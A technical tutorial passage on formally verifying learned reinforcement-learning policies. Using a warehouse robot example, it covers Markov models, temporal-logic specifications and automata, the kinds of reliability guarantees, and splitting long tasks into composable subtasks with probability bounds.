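# Verifying the long-horizon behaviour of learned agents by decomposition, and the limits of the guarantees

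## What is verified, and what counts as a guarantee

Policy verification establishes, by proof, exhaustive computation or statistical testing, how a learned decision rule, called a policy, behaves in its environment. The policy is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase the expected reward. A high reward at the end of training is weak evidence that the policy meets any particular requirement, such as staying out of an area where people work, so engineers check the finished policy against the requirement itself. When the requirement covers hours of operation or has no end date, this check quickly becomes too difficult for the available methods. A common remedy is to split the task into short subtasks, bound the probability of success in each, and combine the bounds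 into one for the whole task.

The example throughout is a warehouse robot that must repeatedly collect a parcel from a shelf and deliver it to a dock, recharging when its battery is low and keeping out of a zone with people. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

### The policy, the environment model and the chain they form

To verify the robot's policy, we need a description of how the warehouse responds to it, and the standard form is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and available action, and labels that mark which basic facts hold in each state. Training also needs a reward function, but verification does not. For the robot, a state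 could consist of its position, its battery level and whether it carries a parcel, with labels such as "at the dock" and "in the people zone". If positions are continuous, probability densities replace the probabilities of individual next states.

The Markov condition requires the probabilities of the next state to depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include whatever affects the future. If it leaves out a robot's battery level, for example, the model gives a fully charged robot and one about to stop the same probabilities for what happens next.

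In the simplest case a policy maps each state to one action. It may also pick actions at random, and Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, uses a wider definition in which the choice can depend on the whole history so far. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, only chances. For a policy π that looks only at the present state, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

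P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

a sum over the actions a. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses this construction for policies that randomise. The result is a Markov chain, here the closed-loop Markov chain, because the policy acts on the environment and the environment's new state feeds back into the policy. Many papers call it the induced chain.

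Verification always applies to a policy together with a model of its environment. Suppose the robot is at the shelf with a parcel and must deliver it to the dock without entering the people zone, with probability at least 0.99. The short aisle leads to the dock with probability 0.97 and into the zone with probability 0.03. The long aisle leads to the dock with probability 0.90 and to a blocked passage with probability 0.10. From the blocked passage, the robot backs out and reaches the dock with probability 0.95, or strays into the zone with probability 0.05. A policy that always takes the short aisle succeeds with probability 0.97. One that always takes the long aisle succeeds with probability 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.995, and one that chooses by a fair coin toss succeeds with probability 0.9825. Only the long-aisle policy meets the requirement, but in a different warehouse the ranking could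 reverse.

Verification here computes the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run of the policy in the environment model meets the specification. A run is the sequence of states and actions from the start. Jothimurugan constructs the satisfaction probability from the probabilities of finite beginnings of runs. The probability of each beginning is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. These products determine a unique probability measure on infinite runs, so a requirement like "keep delivering for ever" has a definite satisfaction probability even though nobody can observe an infinite run in full.

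Small differences in the wording of a requirement can change which behaviour satisfies it. Gross contrasts "collide with probability at most 0.01" with "reach the goal, without colliding on the way, with probability at least 0.99". A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies only the first, since it never collides but also never reaches the goal.

### Why checking single decisions does not settle the matter

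The most mature verification tools for neural networks check single decisions rather than whole runs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise from multi-step verification. A step-wise check determines whether any input in a given set makes the network produce a forbidden output. In the survey's example, a robot's laser scanner registers an obstacle straight ahead, and the check establishes that the network never picks "forward" for any reading within the sensor's noise. This requires no model of the environment, so general-purpose network verifiers can do it. Multi-step verification covers the policy interacting with its environment over a finite or infinite horizon. Only three entries in the survey's comparison table are multi-step.

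The gap between the two matters because a policy's actions affect which states it faces next. The warehouse robot may choose a permissible move at every position and still drift too far from the charger to return on its remaining battery. Or it may choose the left aisle at one junction and the right aisle at the next, each a sensible choice, and circle between them without ever delivering. The risk of failure also grows with the number of steps. If each step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the robot has about a 0.90 probability of getting through 1,000 steps without one, but only about 0.37 for 10,000 steps.

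An experiment by Gross shows the same gap. He had large language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, then repair them against a dataset of optimal actions. In one of six runs on a fuel-reserve requirement, the repair raised agreement with the optimal actions to 98.4%, but the policy no longer met the requirement. After one round of feedback from a check of the whole chain, it did again. Agreement averaged over states doesn't show where the remaining errors are, and a few errors in states the agent always passes through can be enough to violate the requirement.

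### Four claims that all go by the name "verified"

Claims about a policy's reliability come in at least four kinds, and a reader should establish early which kind they are judging.

The most demanding claim is that every run complies. Jothimurugan proved in 2023 that a simulated model of the F1/10 autonomous racing car, starting from any position in a given region, completes any track assembled from five types of segment without hitting a wall. The car's motion in that model is deterministic. A claim about every run is much harder to sustain in a random environment, because one possible bad outcome refutes it, however rare. The warehouse robot's long-aisle policy does not satisfy it. Engineers can make the claim hold by assuming that disturbances never exceed a certain size, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. "Every run" is also stricter than "with probability 1". A robot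 that keeps retrying a grasp that works nine times in ten will eventually succeed with probability 1, but the model still includes a run in which it fails forever.

A weaker claim is that a run complies with probability at least p in a known model. This is usually the right target when the environment is random. If the model is finite and small enough, a program called a probabilistic model checker can compute the probability numerically from the whole model, without simulating any runs. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) did this for a policy that schedules maintenance for three bridges under a shared budget. The trained policy had a 3.5% probability of violating the safety requirement over 20 years, compared with 0% for the best possible policy.

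When computation on the whole chain is infeasible, testers sample runs and report an estimate with a confidence level. Suppose they fix the number of tests in advance and the robot completes 299 independent deliveries without a failure. If its true success probability were below 0.99, this would happen less than 5% of the time, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. The testers can then report a success probability of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence.

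The last category is a high measured success rate with no bound attached. A robot with a true success probability of 0.95 would deliver 50 parcels out of 50 about 8% of the time, so that record does not establish a higher probability. Searching for failures and finding none also belongs in this category. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes this method, known as falsification, as effective at exposing bugs but unable to guarantee correctness when it finds none.

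These four can differ in whether they describe the real system or a model of it, so they don't quite form a ranking from strongest to weakest. A probability computed to six decimal places still describes a model, while 299 deliveries, if they took place in the real warehouse, support a statement about that warehouse, at least under the conditions of the test.

### Sound, complete, and true of what?

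A verification method is sound if everything it certifies is true of the model, and complete if it can certify everything that is true of the model. Suppose a tool computes a box that contains every position the robot could be in after 20 steps, and possibly some it couldn't. The tool is sound because if the box stays clear of the people zone, the robot does too. It is incomplete because an overlap could mean either that the robot might enter the zone or only that the box is too big, so the tool has to return "unknown" for some safe policies.

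Certification requires soundness, because an unsound method can approve bad policies. An incomplete method is less harmful, though it may waste time and reject good policies. Completeness is hard to achieve even for a single network evaluation. Marzari and colleagues note that the exact step-wise problem is NP-hard, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the network. Model checking a finite chain determines whether the property holds, apart from what Gross calls a small numerical error. That error matters when the computed value is very close to the threshold, such as 0.9900001 for a threshold of 0.99.

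Both words refer to the model, and the bridge study shows why this matters. Gross states that its transition probabilities and deterioration rates were artificial, and warns against taking the absolute figures at face value. The study also treats inspectors' condition ratings as the true state of each bridge, although inspectors can differ by several points on the same component. The 3.5% is correct for the model, but further model checking could not establish how it relates to any actual bridge.

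A probability inside the model describes how often runs succeed if the model is right, whereas a confidence level, which can look like the same kind of number, describes the procedure that turned data into a statement. In the 299-delivery test, the testers' method would produce a false report at most once in 20 such campaigns. A confidence level can also apply to the model itself. Suppose the robot's wheels slipped twice in 2,000 recorded turns, and the engineer enters a slip probability of 0.001. The data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 0.003. This uncertainty affects every probability computed from the model but isn't visible in the resulting figures. Marzari and colleagues list this mismatch between model and world among the field's open problems, and over a long horizon even small model errors can add up.

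### Why split the task

The definitions above do not require decomposition. In principle, one could verify the robot's whole working day at once, but two kinds of growth make this difficult.

One is that over-approximation grows. Tools for continuous systems propagate a set of possible states forward and pad it at each step to stay sound. Suppose the set of possible positions for the robot starts 10 centimetres wide and the padding widens it by 5% per step. After 10 steps it is 16 centimetres wide. After 100 steps it is 13 metres wide, and the analysis can no longer rule out that the robot is among the people, even if the real robot never leaves the middle of its aisle. Manganaris and colleagues describe this compounding as a main weakness of early tools for neural controllers.

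The other is the number of states. A warehouse floor of 100 by 100 cells, with 100 battery levels and a parcel on board or not, has 2 million states. Adding one person who can stand in any cell raises that to 20 billion. Tracking a run's progress through a complicated requirement multiplies the count again, and tracking the step number may do so too when the horizon is bounded. Building only the states that the policy can reach, as Gross does, helps a good deal, but the count still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

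Jothimurugan verified a racing car's controller by splitting the track into segments. He gave each segment an entry region and an exit region, proved that the car gets safely from one to the other, and checked that every exit region fits inside the next segment's entry region. Each analysis therefore starts from a box about 8 centimetres wide, however long the track is. This works only because the controller steers the car back towards its line strongly enough for even the padded exit region to fit. The individual proofs were still slow. He cut the entry region of each turn into 1,000 pieces, and a piece took between 6 and 12 hours on average, depending on the turn, with some taking more than 60. Three years later, Marzari and colleagues still named scale as the dominant bottleneck in multi-step verification, and found no standard benchmarks for it.

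The analyst first writes the requirement in a form that a machine can check, usually a temporal logic formula or an automaton, and splits the task into subtasks so that each ends in a region where the next can start. The analyst then finds a lower bound on each subtask's success probability. Where the dynamics are known, the bound comes from a certificate (a function of the state that implies the bound if it satisfies certain local conditions) or another proof. Where they are unknown, it comes from trials or a model built on data. The analyst combines these bounds into one for the whole task, handling duties that recur forever separately, and subtracts the most that errors in the environment model could lower the success probability over the horizon. The result is reported with its assumptions, which are monitored while the robot works.

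## Writing the requirement so that a machine can check it

The instruction "deliver parcels and stay away from people" does not specify how often, in what order or for how long. A temporal specification removes this ambiguity by using a language with exact rules to state requirements on the order, repetition or conditions of events along a run. The standard language is linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas are built from the labels of the environment model, such as "dock" and "zone", and each formula is either true or false of a given infinite run.

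### The operators, and four requirements for the robot

LTL combines labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds temporal operators. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, define them as follows, for any step of a run:

- X φ ("next"): φ is true at the next step.
- G φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later step.
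- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

"Until" is the basic operator, because F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ for ¬F¬φ. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first step, so a formula with no temporal operator constrains only that step.

"Fetch, then deliver" becomes F(shelf ∧ F dock), which means the robot is at the shelf at some point and at the dock at that moment or later. The formula allows an earlier visit to the dock, sets no time limit and does not require the robot to pick anything up. The similar formula F shelf ∧ F dock requires both visits but allows them in either order.

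The requirement to keep out of the people zone can be written as G ¬zone, but a robot that never moves satisfies it. The formula also covers only the robot's positions at the model's time steps. If the robot travels two metres per step, it can cut across a corner of the zone without any state being labelled "zone".

The formula for "whenever the battery is low, recharge" is G(low → F charger). It puts no limit on the delay, and one visit to the charger satisfies the requirement for every earlier step at which the battery was low. If a modelling mistake keeps the label "low" from ever appearing, every policy satisfies the formula. Without the G, the formula requires a visit to the charger only if the battery is low at the first step, when it is presumably full.

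"Keep delivering for ever" is usually written GF dock, meaning that the robot is at the dock infinitely often. A robot parked at the dock satisfies this formula without making any deliveries. Adding GF shelf forces the robot to keep travelling between the dock and the shelf, although the time between deliveries may still grow without limit. Swapping the operators gives FG dock, which requires the robot to stay at the dock for ever from some point on.

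Mistakes of this kind are common even among specialists. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students on an applied logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. The researchers got 15% of their translations from LTL into English wrong. In translating from English into LTL, which is the skill needed to write specifications, the researchers got 28% wrong and the students 47%. The most common error was a missing G. Many participants, including 9 of the 11 students interviewed, also believed that x U y can hold even if y never happens. They would read ¬zone U dock as allowing the robot to wander for ever, when the formula actually requires it to reach the dock.

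The researchers' 28% comes from only 58 answers, and some of the students' answers that were counted as errors fit another reasonable reading of the English. Greenman and colleagues suspect that participants would have avoided certain mistakes if they had also had to produce one run that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. An analyst can easily take this precaution before verification starts, and should include a run in which the robot never moves.

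### What a finite run can settle

Testers and monitors observe only finite runs. How much they can conclude from a run depends on the class of the formula. Yang and colleagues use seven classes, which go back to work by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli in 1987.

| Class | Example for the robot | What a finite run can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | ¬zone ∧ X ¬zone (out of the zone for two steps) | Proves or refutes it by a fixed step |
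| Guarantee | F(shelf ∧ F dock) | Can prove it, cannot refute it |
| Safety | G ¬zone | Can refute it, cannot prove it |
| Obligation: logical combinations of guarantee and safety | F dock ∧ G ¬zone | Can refute this example, cannot prove it |
| Persistence | FG charger (in the end, stays at the charger) | Neither |
| Recurrence | GF dock | Neither |
| Reactivity: logical combinations of recurrence and persistence | GF order → GF dock (if orders keep coming, deliveries do too) | Neither |

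Every run that satisfies a guarantee formula has a finite beginning that proves it does, and every run that violates a safety formula has a finite beginning that proves the violation. The reach-avoid task ¬zone U dock belongs to the guarantee class. A tester can record a failure if the robot enters the zone before reaching the dock, but can never do so if the robot wanders forever without entering the zone or reaching the dock.

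The recharging rule is a recurrence property, although it looks like a safety property, because however long the robot has ignored a low battery, it could still turn back at the next step. With a deadline, as in "whenever the battery is low, reach the charger within 50 steps", it becomes a safety property. "Deliver within 200 steps" is finitary. The test with 299 deliveries in the previous section needs such a deadline, because without one nobody could say when a delivery had failed. Deadlines are long-winded in plain LTL. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms. The class of a property also determines what an agent can learn from finitely many samples, which the section on model errors discusses.

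### From a formula to an automaton

To check a formula, a program first turns it into an automaton. This has a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting state, and a rule that gives the next memory state from the present one and the labels of the current step. Take "fetch, then deliver, and keep out of the zone until the delivery", and assume that no position carries two of the labels "shelf", "dock" and "zone":

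φ = ¬zone U (shelf ∧ ψ), where ψ = ¬zone U dock.

The construction works out, after each step, what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. It relies on the identity

α U β = β ∨ (α ∧ X(α U β)).

Either β is true now, or α is true now and the same until-formula holds from the next step. Starting from φ, there are three cases:

- In the zone, both alternatives fail, so the remaining requirement is "false".
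- At the shelf, the run can use this visit, which leaves ψ, or rely on a later one, which leaves φ. Any run that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, so "ψ or φ" simplifies to ψ.
- Anywhere else, φ remains.

From ψ, reaching the dock leads to "true", entering the zone leads to "false", and any other position leaves ψ unchanged. Nothing changes after "true" or "false". The automaton therefore has four states, which we name *fetch*, *deliver*, *done* and *failed*. It moves from *fetch* to *deliver* at the shelf, from *deliver* to *done* at the dock, and from either *fetch* or *deliver* to *failed* in the zone. Visiting the dock during *fetch* has no effect. A run satisfies φ exactly when the automaton reaches *done*.

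Requirements with no end point need a different test for success. The automaton for G(low → F charger) has two states, *clear* and *owed*. It moves to *owed* when the battery is low and the agent is away from the charger, and back to *clear* when the agent visits the charger. The run satisfies the formula if the automaton is in *clear* infinitely often. A requirement that a run visit a marked set of states infinitely often is called a Büchi condition.

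A Streett condition is more general and consists of pairs (A, B) of sets of states. For every pair, the run must visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. A Büchi condition is the case of one pair in which A contains all states. The formula GF order → GF dock also takes one pair, with A for steps where an order arrives and B for steps at the dock. As Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) recall, deterministic automata with Streett conditions cover all omega-regular properties, which are the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. LTL covers only some of these. For example, it cannot express "at every second step the robot is at a checkpoint, wherever it is in between", but an automaton with a two-step counter can.

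Both automata above are deterministic, because the labels leave only one possible next state. A nondeterministic automaton may offer several, and it accepts a run if some series of choices works. For FG charger, the choice is when to start requiring that the robot never leave the charger again. The right moment depends on the rest of the run, which is still random at that point, so combining such an automaton with a random environment does not in general give the correct probability. *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (Křetínský and Esparza, 2012) explains that the traditional method builds a nondeterministic automaton and then makes it deterministic, which often produces a larger automaton than necessary. It gives a direct translation for formulas built from F and G, and *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives one for all of LTL.

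No translation avoids rapid growth in the worst case. According to *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022), the growth from LTL is exponential for nondeterministic automata and double-exponential for deterministic ones. Ignoring constants, a double exponential 2^(2ⁿ) is 256 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4 and more than 4 billion for n = 5. Most requirements engineers write stay far below this; φ, for example, needs only four states. A more common problem is that requirements accumulate. Ten independent rules like the recharging rule need one bit of memory each, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 automaton states.

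### The product with the environment model

The next step runs the automaton alongside the closed-loop Markov chain of policy and environment. Each state of this product is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q records how far the run has got with the requirement. If L(s) stands for the labels of s, and T for the automaton's rule, the transition probabilities are

P((s, q) → (s′, q′)) = P(s′ | s) if q′ = T(q, L(s)), and 0 otherwise.

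The automaton only keeps a record and does not affect the robot's movements. The probability that the original chain satisfies the specification therefore equals the probability that the product meets the automaton's acceptance condition. Abate and Ichtchenko state this equality for chains with general state spaces, including continuous ones.

The warehouse model in the previous section had 2 million states. Pairing each with four automaton states gives 8 million. Once the automaton is in *done* or *failed*, the robot's position no longer matters, so each outcome needs only one state, and the total falls to 2 × 2,000,000 + 2 = 4,000,002. With the ten recharging-type rules instead, the product has about 2 billion states before removing combinations that the policy can never reach.

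Checking φ now means finding the probability that the product reaches *done*. Let x(s, q) be this probability from the pair (s, q). It is 1 in *done* and 0 in *failed*, and everywhere else

x(s, q) = Σ x(s′, T(q, L(s))) · P(s′ | s),

a sum over the next states s′. The correct answer is the smallest non-negative solution. The word "smallest" matters because, if the robot can get stuck circling between two aisles, the equation on its own would allow any value there, while the true probability of delivery is 0.

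If the product is finite, checking a requirement that lasts for ever also reduces to calculating the probability of reaching certain states. With probability 1, a finite Markov chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. Such a group meets the recharging rule if it contains a state with the automaton in *clear*. It meets a Streett condition if, for each pair, it contains no state from A or at least one from B. The probability of satisfying the requirement is the probability of reaching a group that meets it. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) uses this method through the model checker PRISM, with Rabin conditions, which are closely related to Streett conditions. With continuous positions the chain is no longer finite, so the analyst needs the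 certificates described in the section on endless repetition.

A policy that takes only s as input may also need the automaton state q. At the same junction, the robot should turn towards the shelf during *fetch* and towards the dock during *deliver*. In our model, s records whether a parcel is on board, which is normally enough to determine the correct turn. Otherwise, q would have to be part of the policy's input.

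### Choosing a narrower language

Full LTL describes single runs, so the required probability has to be written outside the formula, as in P≥0.99[φ]. It also cannot express "wherever the robot is, it could still get back to the charger", because that depends on the different continuations possible from a state. Several other languages express less than LTL to make checking simpler, or add features it lacks.

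Finite-run LTL, or LTLf, keeps the same operators but evaluates them on runs that end. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, give the changed rules, under which X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is. LTLf suits jobs with a definite end, but it changes the meaning of formulas for repetition. On a finite run, GF dock is true exactly when the robot is at the dock at the last step, so it no longer requires the robot to keep delivering.

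SpectRL builds tasks out of reach-avoid pieces. As Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, define it, a specification is one of four things: "achieve b", which requires reaching a state where b holds; "φ ensuring b", which requires completing φ while b holds throughout; "φ₁; φ₂", meaning φ₁ and then φ₂; or "φ₁ or φ₂". The delivery task is

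(achieve shelf; achieve dock) ensuring ¬zone.

A run satisfies a SpectRL specification as soon as some finite beginning of the run does. SpectRL therefore cannot express G ¬zone, GF dock or a recharging rule with no end date, and the robot may enter the zone after the delivery without violating the specification. SpectRL also has no "and" between tasks, so visiting two places in either order must be written as an "or" of both orders. For five places, this means listing 120 orders.

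The claim by Žikelić and colleagues that SpectRL covers every finitary LTL formula needs a qualification under their printed definitions. "Achieve" allows any delay, so "achieve a; achieve b" cannot require b at the very next step, and a deadline needs a clock among the state variables. In return, the analyst gets a task already split into reach-avoid subtasks, in a graph whose number of nodes grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

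Signal temporal logic (STL), which Roy and colleagues describe as the continuous-time extension of LTL, works with measured quantities and clock time. It can require the robot to come within half a metre of the dock in the next 120 seconds. STL can also give a margin, such as the robot staying 30 centimetres clear of the zone. This margin is a distance, not a probability. STL with bounded time windows cannot require something to keep recurring for ever.

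Discounted variants are popular in training because reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. One of them, geometric LTL, gives each temporal operator a random time limit. Suppose F dock has a 1% chance of expiring at each step. A robot that always reaches the dock after exactly 100 steps then scores 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, although its satisfaction probability for the ordinary F dock is 1. The score therefore depends on speed as well as reliability. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that some LTL formulas have no equivalent in discounted rewards on a fixed MDP, even if the reward function has a finite memory.

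### Learning a specification from examples

Because people make mistakes when writing formulas, researchers have tried to derive formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour. In the standard version of the problem, which Neider and Roy survey, the input is a set of positive runs and a set of negative runs, and the output is the smallest LTL formula that is true of every positive run and no negative run. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) treats the same problem for finite runs.

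Asking for the smallest formula prevents overfitting. Otherwise, a program could list the step at which each good run first differs from each bad one, producing a formula that fits the examples perfectly but is useless for new runs. Without negative examples, however, the smallest formula that fits is always "true", whatever the positive runs are. Negative examples can be hard to get, since nobody wants a robot to misbehave around people just to collect them. Neider and Roy describe one remedy, which is to set a maximum size and look for a formula that is true of all the examples and has no stricter alternative within that size that is also true of them all. If some labels are wrong, a program can instead minimise the share of misclassified runs, but the formula it returns will then contradict some of the examples.

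Even with clean data from both sides, a learned formula may leave out part of the requirement. Roy and colleagues built PriTL, a tool that learns from whole Markov chains instead of single runs and attaches a probability threshold to each formula. They tested it on policies for a slippery grid with two campsites, a and b, and several holes. In one test, the good policies were trained to reach a and avoid the holes, and the bad ones only to reach a. PriTL returned "avoid the holes, with probability above 0.76". This correctly describes how the two groups differ, but it omits reaching a, which both groups were trained to do, so an agent that never moves would satisfy it.

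In another test, the task was to reach a and then b, written F(a ∧ F b), and the bad examples were less reliable policies for the same task. Given 10 chains, PriTL returned a formula that specified only a high probability of reaching b. With more chains, the formula specified high probabilities of reaching a and of reaching b, but not the order. The formula solved the learning problem because it separated the good examples from the bad ones, but it did not recover the task.

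Requirements about endless behaviour are also hard to learn from real logs. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) deals with formulas in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the system. Each benchmark had 20 positive and 20 negative generated runs of length 6, each with an ending that repeats for ever. This loop describes an infinite run in finite form, so it can show that the robot will always return to the dock. A real robot's log has no such loop, so a log of 400 deliveries fits both "delivers for ever" and "delivers 400 times and then stops". Half of the generated runs were random, and many of these broke the assumptions. Such runs satisfy the formula whatever the system does, so they reveal little about what the system must guarantee.

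A learned formula can still serve as a first draft. The analyst then has to add the requirements that both the good and bad examples met, and test the result on runs not used in the learning.

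## Splitting a long task into subtasks that fit together

The automaton for "fetch, then deliver" already shows where to split the task, since its states *fetch* and *deliver* each represent a reach-avoid task. A longer specification becomes a graph of such tasks, and the analyst spends most of the work ensuring that each task ends where the next can begin.

### From a specification to a graph of regions

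Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, call this an abstract graph. It has no cycles, and its vertices are regions of the state space, with one start vertex and at least one final vertex. Each edge has a set of safe runs, which are the runs allowed from its first region to its second.

The structure of a formula in SpectRL, the language of reach-avoid pieces from the previous section, determines how its graph is built. "Achieve shelf" gives an edge from a start vertex to a shelf vertex. Putting "achieve dock" after it adds an edge from the shelf to the dock. "Ensuring ¬zone" removes from every edge the runs that touch the zone, and "or" merges the start vertices of two graphs. Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows some path from the start to a final vertex, visiting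 the regions in order and staying safe in between.

The low-battery branch takes more thought. Suppose the robot should go straight to the dock if it has at least 40% battery at the shelf, and otherwise recharge first. SpectRL has no "if", and Jothimurugan and colleagues list conditionals and repetition among the features still to add. The analyst can get round this by including the battery level in the regions, which gives a graph with two paths:

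- start → shelf with battery at 40% or more → dock
- start → shelf with battery below 40% → charger → dock

In SpectRL, an "or" joins these two paths, and it normally means the agent chooses between them. DiRL, the learning algorithm that Jothimurugan and colleagues built on abstract graphs, trains one policy per edge, estimates each edge's success probability and returns only the path with the highest product of these probabilities. But the robot doesn't choose its battery level at the shelf, so verification has to cover both paths.

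The graph is also weaker than the recharging rule G(low → F charger), because it checks the battery only at the shelf. If the battery runs low on the way to the dock, the robot does not have to recharge. The graph also has no cycles, so it describes only one delivery rather than a full working day.

### The interface of a subtask

An edge specifies two regions and a set of safe runs. To verify it separately from the others, the analyst also needs a time limit and a target probability. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) defines a subtask by an entry region I, an exit region F, a time limit T and a required probability p. A policy meets the subtask if, from every state in I, it reaches F within T steps with probability at least p. In the paper's labyrinth example, each subtask crosses one room, some rooms contain lava that ends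 the run, and the whole route must succeed with probability at least 0.95. The paper's method can also compute each subtask's required probability from that of the whole task, using a high-level model described in the section on combining bounds.

A first attempt at interfaces for the robot might look like this. All four subtasks must also avoid the zone.

| Subtask | Entry region | Exit region | Time limit | Required success |
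|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Charger, no parcel, battery at least 90% | Shelf, parcel on board, battery at least 15% | 200 steps | 0.99 |
| Deliver | Shelf, parcel on board, battery at least 40% | Dock | 150 steps | 0.99 |
| Recharge | Shelf, parcel on board, battery from 15% to below 40% | Charger, parcel on board, battery at least 90% | 400 steps | 0.99 |
| Deliver from charger | Charger, parcel on board, battery at least 90% | Dock | 250 steps | 0.99 |

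Neary and colleagues call a collection of subtasks composable if each exit region lies either wholly inside or wholly outside each entry region. The same subtasks can then follow a given subtask, whichever state in its exit region it ends in.

The table fails this test. The exit region of Fetch overlaps the entry region of Deliver but is not contained in it, because Fetch may end with 30% battery and Deliver's guarantee doesn't apply below 40%. The sequence "Fetch, Deliver" could therefore fail often even if all four bounds hold.

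One repair is to count an arrival with the battery below 40% as a failure of Fetch. But if this happens on one trip in ten, Fetch cannot have a success bound above 0.90. It is usually better to merge the other three subtasks into one, "leave the shelf", whose entry region is the whole exit region of Fetch. Its policy reads the battery level and follows one of the two paths to the dock. Every entry state belongs to one of the paths, so the lower of their two bounds holds for the merged subtask, with a time limit of 650 steps.

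### Why the bound must hold from every entry state

Neary and colleagues require the success probability p to hold from every entry state. DiRL instead estimates an edge's success probability as an average over the states where the earlier policies arrive when they succeed. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed path with fixed policies, the product of the exact averages is a lower bound on the path's success probability. But these averages apply only to that path.

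Suppose the delivery policy succeeds with probability 0.999 when the robot leaves from the left side of the shelf and 0.80 when it leaves from the right, where a pillar blocks the scanner. If the fetch policy arrives on the left 95% of the time, the delivery policy's average success rate is 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 0.989. If someone then retrains the fetch policy for speed and it arrives on each side half the time, the average falls to about 0.90, even though the delivery policy hasn't changed. An analyst who kept the old figure would overstate the robot's reliability.

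The every-state bound is 0.80 in both cases. It still holds after the retraining, and also if the subtask follows a different predecessor or comes up in an unplanned order. But it is pessimistic, since the robot did much better than 0.80 with the original fetch policy. Redrawing the entry region can close most of this gap. If the region contains only the left side, the subtask's bound is 0.999, and arrivals on the right count as failures of Fetch. If Fetch has no other failures, the bound for the two subtasks together is about 0.95.

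An every-state bound is 0 if the entry region includes even one state where the robot gets stuck, however rarely the robot stops there. Much of the work on splitting tasks is therefore about drawing the regions well.

### Splitting by hand: the racing car's driving modes

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) first published the racing-car proof from Jothimurugan's dissertation in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*. They split the task themselves into five driving modes, one for each type of track segment (straight, left turn, right turn, sharp left turn and sharp right turn), and each mode has its own neural controller.

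Ivanov and colleagues prove that the car crosses each segment safely within a bounded number of steps. They also have to show that each exit region leads into the next entry region. Because the car doesn't know which segment comes next, they check this for every pair of modes, 25 in all.

A separate network, the mode predictor, uses 1,081 laser measurements of the distance to the walls to predict which mode the car is in and pick the controller. At the start of a sharp turn, the corner can be out of the laser's range, and the readings then look just like those on a straight. Ivanov and colleagues verify the predictor and the five controllers together, so the proof also covers steps where the predictor picks the wrong controller.

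The regions come from simulated runs, which show that certain states lead to a crash, and that a region containing one state must also contain another because the car moves from the first to the second. A program fits boxes to these constraints, and a verification tool then tries to prove that the boxes work. If the proof succeeds, the guarantee holds even though the boxes came from examples.

The car's motion is deterministic, so a track of a thousand segments is as safe as a track of one. In a random environment, the number of segments would matter. Certificates can also be built around subtasks chosen by hand. Mandal (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, designed a sequence of certificates to verify a learned spacecraft controller.

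### Searching for an order that works

Sometimes a new task must be done with existing controllers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, start from a set of neural controllers, each trained to drive a robot towards one region. They assume nothing about how well the controllers were trained. Their program takes a specification that a finite run can satisfy and searches for a sequence of these controllers that satisfies it from every state in a starting set.

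The program turns the formula into an automaton and treats each move between memory states as a reach-avoid task. It then searches depth-first from the starting state. For each move, it takes a candidate controller and computes, step by step, a set meant to contain every position the robot could reach. The move passes if these sets stay clear of the forbidden regions and the last set lies entirely inside the target. That set then becomes the starting set for the next move. If no controller works, the program backtracks and tries another route through the automaton.

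This approach needs no predefined entry regions, and the subtasks fit together by construction. But the result holds only for this sequence of subtasks and this starting set, so changing their order requires a new computation.

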